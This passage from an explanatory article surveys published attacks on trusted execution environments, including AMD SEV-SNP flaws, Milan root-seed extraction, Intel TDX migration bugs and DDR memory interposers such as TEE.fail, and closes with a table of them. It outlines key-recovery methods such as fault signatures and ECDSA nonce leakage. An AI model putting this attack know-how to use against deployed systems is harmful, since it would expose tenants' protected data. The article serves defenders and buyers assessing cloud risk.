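- s is the faulty signature, m is the number the program was signing, and e is part of the public key.
- gcd is the greatest common divisor, which a computer can find quickly even for very large numbers.

For example, take p = 3, q = 11, e = 3 and m = 2. The correct signature is 29. If the half for q is wrong, the program might produce 8 instead. Then 8³ − 2 = 510, and the greatest common divisor of 510 and 33 is 3, one of the secret primes. Anyone who knows one prime can divide N by it to get the other, and then calculate the private key.

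Zhang and colleagues found the synchronisation flaw in all eight chips they list, from Zen 1 to Zen 5. They report the four attacks on Zen 4 and Zen 5, but the only Zen 5 chip they list is a desktop model, to which SEV-SNP attacks don't apply. Before publication in January 2026, AMD told them it had released microcode patches to its customers. A provider that can't install the patch can turn off simultaneous multithreading.

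### The stolen root seed on EPYC Milan

Tenants can rely on these patches only if they can tell whether a machine has them. On AMD's third-generation EPYC (Milan) processors, its first with SEV-SNP, a host may be able to misreport this.

AMD designed the signing keys for attestation to prevent such lies. Earlier versions of SEV used one fixed key per chip, so an attacker could load old firmware with a known flaw, steal the key and sign reports claiming any version. SEV-SNP gives each firmware version its own key, derived from a secret root seed in the chip by repeated hashing. In simplified form:

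xᵢ₋₁ = H(xᵢ), where x₂₅₅ is the root seed

Firmware version i receives xᵢ and derives its signing key from it. Suppose version 20 has a flaw that version 24 fixes. An attacker who breaks into version 20 gets x₂₀ and can hash it to calculate x₁₉, but would have to reverse the hash function to reach x₂₄. An attacker who has the root seed can calculate x₂₄ by hashing the seed 231 times.

Shen and Qin obtained the root seed using only software. Their attack assumes full control of the host and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard. They first exploited a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021, which let them run their own code on the security co-processor. AMD can't stop a Milan chip from accepting the old, vulnerable firmware because the code that loads it is permanently built into the chip.

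The next failure was in the fuses, the one-time switches that store the seed. AMD had blocked the co-processor's later software from reading the fuses but not from changing them, and being able to change them was enough to recover the seed. Other researchers had extracted such seeds in 2021 by disturbing the chip's voltage, but they needed physical access.

A host that has the seed can run vulnerable firmware and sign a report that lists the latest version. It could also sign a report for an unprotected virtual machine. The hospital can't solve this by requiring a newer version, because the host can calculate the key for every version.

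AMD published a security brief on the first part of the attack on 12 May 2026. When Shen and Qin reported the second part, AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed. This is a poor answer because versioned keys are meant to keep attestation reliable even when an attacker can run old, flawed firmware, and here they failed to do so.

The researchers suggest write-protecting the fuses and using working error checks on their contents, though these changes would mainly help future chips. For patient records, the hospital should probably refuse reports from Milan processors unless it trusts whoever controls the host.

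### Google's review of Intel TDX 1.5

Intel's software has had serious flaws too. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026) describes a 2025 joint project by Google and Intel. Version 1.5 of the TDX module can move a running CVM to another server, for instance so the provider can repair the first. This and other new features added 34,862 lines of code to the trusted computing base.

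The review found five vulnerabilities. The worst, CVE-2025-30513, scored 7.9 out of 10 and gave a malicious host complete access to a CVM. The module imports a CVM's settings in stages and can pause between them. During a pause, the host could call another setup function that changed the settings and then failed. The module resumed the import without rechecking the settings, so the host could turn on debugging for a CVM whose owner had forbidden it.

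The host could then obtain the key that encrypts the CVM's data during migration. It didn't need a second server because one machine could act as both sender and receiver. The attack worked only on CVMs whose settings allowed migration. Swidowski and colleagues advise that, until the fix is fully deployed, customers check in the attestation report that migration is off, and that they review the migration policy carefully after that.

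The other four flaws, scored 4.1 to 4.4, leaked parts of the TDX module's own memory. One exposed up to 8 kilobytes at a time. Such leaks don't directly reveal patient records, but they can weaken defences against other attacks.

Intel says it fixed all five flaws in module versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, depending on the processor, and supplied updates between September and December 2025. After the public disclosure in February 2026, Intel planned to change its attestation data so that tenants could identify machines without the update. Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws against its CVM customers. In 2023, Google had asked Intel to publish the source code of the firmware that checks the machine's configuration at startup, but the reviewers still couldn't see it.

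### Interposers on DDR4 memory

Software patches can't stop someone from attaching equipment to the memory wiring. In 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that place an interposer between a memory module and its socket. Two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on DDR4, the older of the two memory types now common in servers.

WireTap only observes memory traffic, without altering it. AES-XTS encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. This let the researchers build a dictionary that matched ciphertexts to known values. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, they extracted a signing key for SGX attestation in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of hardware. They then used a forged attestation report to join a blockchain's test network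 and received a secret that its members share.

Battering RAM creates an alias, a second address through which an attacker can reach protected data, by altering the signals it carries. An earlier attack, BadRAM, created aliases by making a memory module report twice its real size, which startup checks can detect. Battering RAM turns on its alias only after the machine has started and passed those checks.

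Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) describes both attacks as specific to its third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4. Newer servers, which use DDR5, turned out to be vulnerable as well.

### TEE.fail and the theft of Intel's attestation key

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a DDR5 interposer for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They used it to attack Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 chips. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, to place the right data on the memory module being observed.

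The main target was the key that Intel's hardware uses to certify its attestation keys. It belongs to an enclave that signs with ECDSA. If someone learns k, the secret random number behind one signature, the private key d follows from public values:

d = (s × k − z) × r⁻¹ (mod n)

- r and s are the two parts of the signature.
- z is derived from the hash of the signed message, and n is a fixed public number.
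- r⁻¹ is the number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by r and divided by n.

The signing program handles k in small pieces. If k has 256 bits and the program takes 4 at a time, it prepares a table of 16 values, one for each possible piece, and then looks up 64 entries in turn. Careful code hides which address holds the selected value. But that value still passes through memory in encrypted form, and the encryption is deterministic, so its ciphertext can match one that the attacker has already recorded. The researchers matched each lookup to an entry in the table and recovered k from a single signing operation.

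The machine was fully updated, and Intel's attestation system rated it as such. With the machine's key, the researchers could create their own attestation keys and use them on any computer to sign any SGX or TDX report. According to the Ethereum forum post, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

The attack also broke NVIDIA's GPU attestation without touching the GPU. Only the CPU's report connects a genuine GPU to the CVM that is supposed to be using it, and the researchers could forge that report. They presented a report from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own machine's GPU, and ran work with no TEE protection. They demonstrated this with two applications built on dstack, a toolkit for running containers in TDX. One was a front end for a language model, so a user could have checked both reports and still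 sent prompts to an unprotected machine.

Protecting Intel's key better would not be enough, because the researchers also extracted a private key directly from an enclave of Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential programs. That key gave them the network's master key. On AMD's Zen 5, they recovered signing keys from OpenSSL inside a CVM despite Ciphertext Hiding, which restricts only the host's software.

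### Are physical attacks the vendors' problem?

Intel stated that the TEE.fail attack "does not change" its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. It has also told the researchers that no microcode update can change the encryption on existing processors. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it doesn't plan to provide mitigations, and pointed to the limits in its original white paper. Both positions are broadly consistent with the threat models the companies had published.

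Chuang and colleagues answer that many people use TEEs in ways that don't fit those limits. Some blockchain networks let anyone with a valid attestation report join from anywhere, so that users don't have to trust the operator. On those networks, the attacker may own the server. The Confidential Computing Consortium's wider scope also makes the vendors' exclusion harder for an ordinary buyer to anticipate. Still, the two sides give similar practical advice, since the researchers also say that users must make sure they trust their cloud.

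Defenders of large clouds usually reply that the buildings are guarded. The Ethereum forum post, written by an employee of a company that builds on TEEs, describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical security at Google's data centres. This is a good defence against outsiders, who can't walk in and attach an interposer. Even an employee would have to bring in equipment, install it on a running server and remove it unnoticed, and several people might have to cooperate.

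The guards, though, work for the cloud provider, the party the hospital wanted to exclude. By the post's estimate, TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes once someone has access. If the provider's management approved the work, the building's security would protect the attacker. Confidential computing would still make spying harder, because the provider would have to send someone to the machine instead of copying memory remotely. But the hospital again has to trust the provider to be honest, at least about its buildings and staff.

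A government could also compel the provider to help. The forum post notes that US authorities issued over 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. These letters are weak evidence of a threat to TEEs, since a demand for records is very different from an order to tamper with a server. The post also suggests that a government could obtain signing keys from Intel or AMD, which its author calls speculative.

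The guards also protect the hospital only if it can tell that its CVM is in the data center they guard, which an ordinary attestation report doesn't show. According to the forum post, Google's ordinary TDX machines carried no Google signature proving this, and anyone could run Google's published firmware on their own TDX server and get a matching report. Microsoft's Azure does provide such a signature, but the hardware measures Microsoft's software layer instead of the customer's operating system.

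### TEE Anchor and proof of who holds the machine

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a simple way to close this gap. Every processor with a current TEE has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificates. An organisation such as a cloud provider would read the identifier of each server it controls and sign a certificate for it. When the hospital received a report, it would accept the machine only if:

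valid report ∧ valid organisation certificate ∧ ID in report evidence = ID in certificate

An attacker might extract the key from a server at home and copy a certificate that the cloud provider has published for one of its own servers. The manufacturer's certificates tie the stolen key to the attacker's chip, whose identifier doesn't match the one in the provider's certificate, so the hospital rejects the machine. If the provider sells or loses a server, it can revoke that server's certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

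In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The *Proof of Cloud* design, which uses a TPM to link a machine to its owner, needs 300 to 550 milliseconds for the TPM's signature alone. AMD and Intel have their own schemes, but AMD's is mainly for cloud providers, and each works only on its own company's processors. TEE Anchor covers SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm CCA, although Sakurai tested the Arm version in an emulator because no production hardware was available.

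TEE Anchor can't show that the organisation deserves trust. A dishonest provider could certify a server in its own attack laboratory. An honest provider could also unknowingly certify a second-hand or intercepted server whose key someone had already extracted. Sakurai leaves such cases out of scope and suggests resetting Intel machines before use. A reset probably wouldn't help with Milan, because its seed is in permanent fuses. Because the Milan attack needs no physical access, a rogue administrator could also carry it out on a server that the organisation had certified correctly.

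Sakurai also argues that TEE Anchor reduces the risk of diversion and relay attacks on attested TLS. The argument is convincing for diversion to an attacker's own machine. For relay attacks, Sakurai assumes that a private key can leak only through physical access, but bugs in the tenant's software could also leak it.

The table lists the attacks by the access the attacker needs. "Secrecy" means the attacker can read protected data, and "integrity" means the attacker can change the data or what the program does.

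| Attack | Access needed | Property broken | Affected hardware or software | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and startup firmware | Secrecy, integrity, attestation | AMD Zen 5; older chips not tested | Apparently yes, according to Shen and Qin |
| BREAKFAST | Hypervisor | Secrecy, integrity, attestation | AMD Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Unconfirmed; AMD has issued two CVEs |
| StackWarp | Hypervisor, with multithreading on | Integrity, which can also expose secrets | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5; matters only with SEV | Yes, in microcode |
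| Milan seed extraction | Host software and stored firmware | Attestation | AMD EPYC Milan | No; AMD sees no need for action |
| TDX migration flaw | Hypervisor, if the CVM allows migration | Secrecy, integrity | TDX module 1.5 before the fixed versions | Yes |
| Four other TDX flaws | Hypervisor or a malicious CVM | Secrecy of the module's own memory | TDX module before the fixed versions | Yes |
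| WireTap | Physical | Secrecy, attestation | Third-generation Intel Xeon with DDR4 | No; out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Physical | Secrecy | Third-generation Intel Xeon with DDR4, according to Intel | No; out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Physical, plus the operating system | Secrecy; attestation on Intel and, through it, NVIDIA | Fourth- and fifth-generation Intel Xeon, Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 | No; out of scope |
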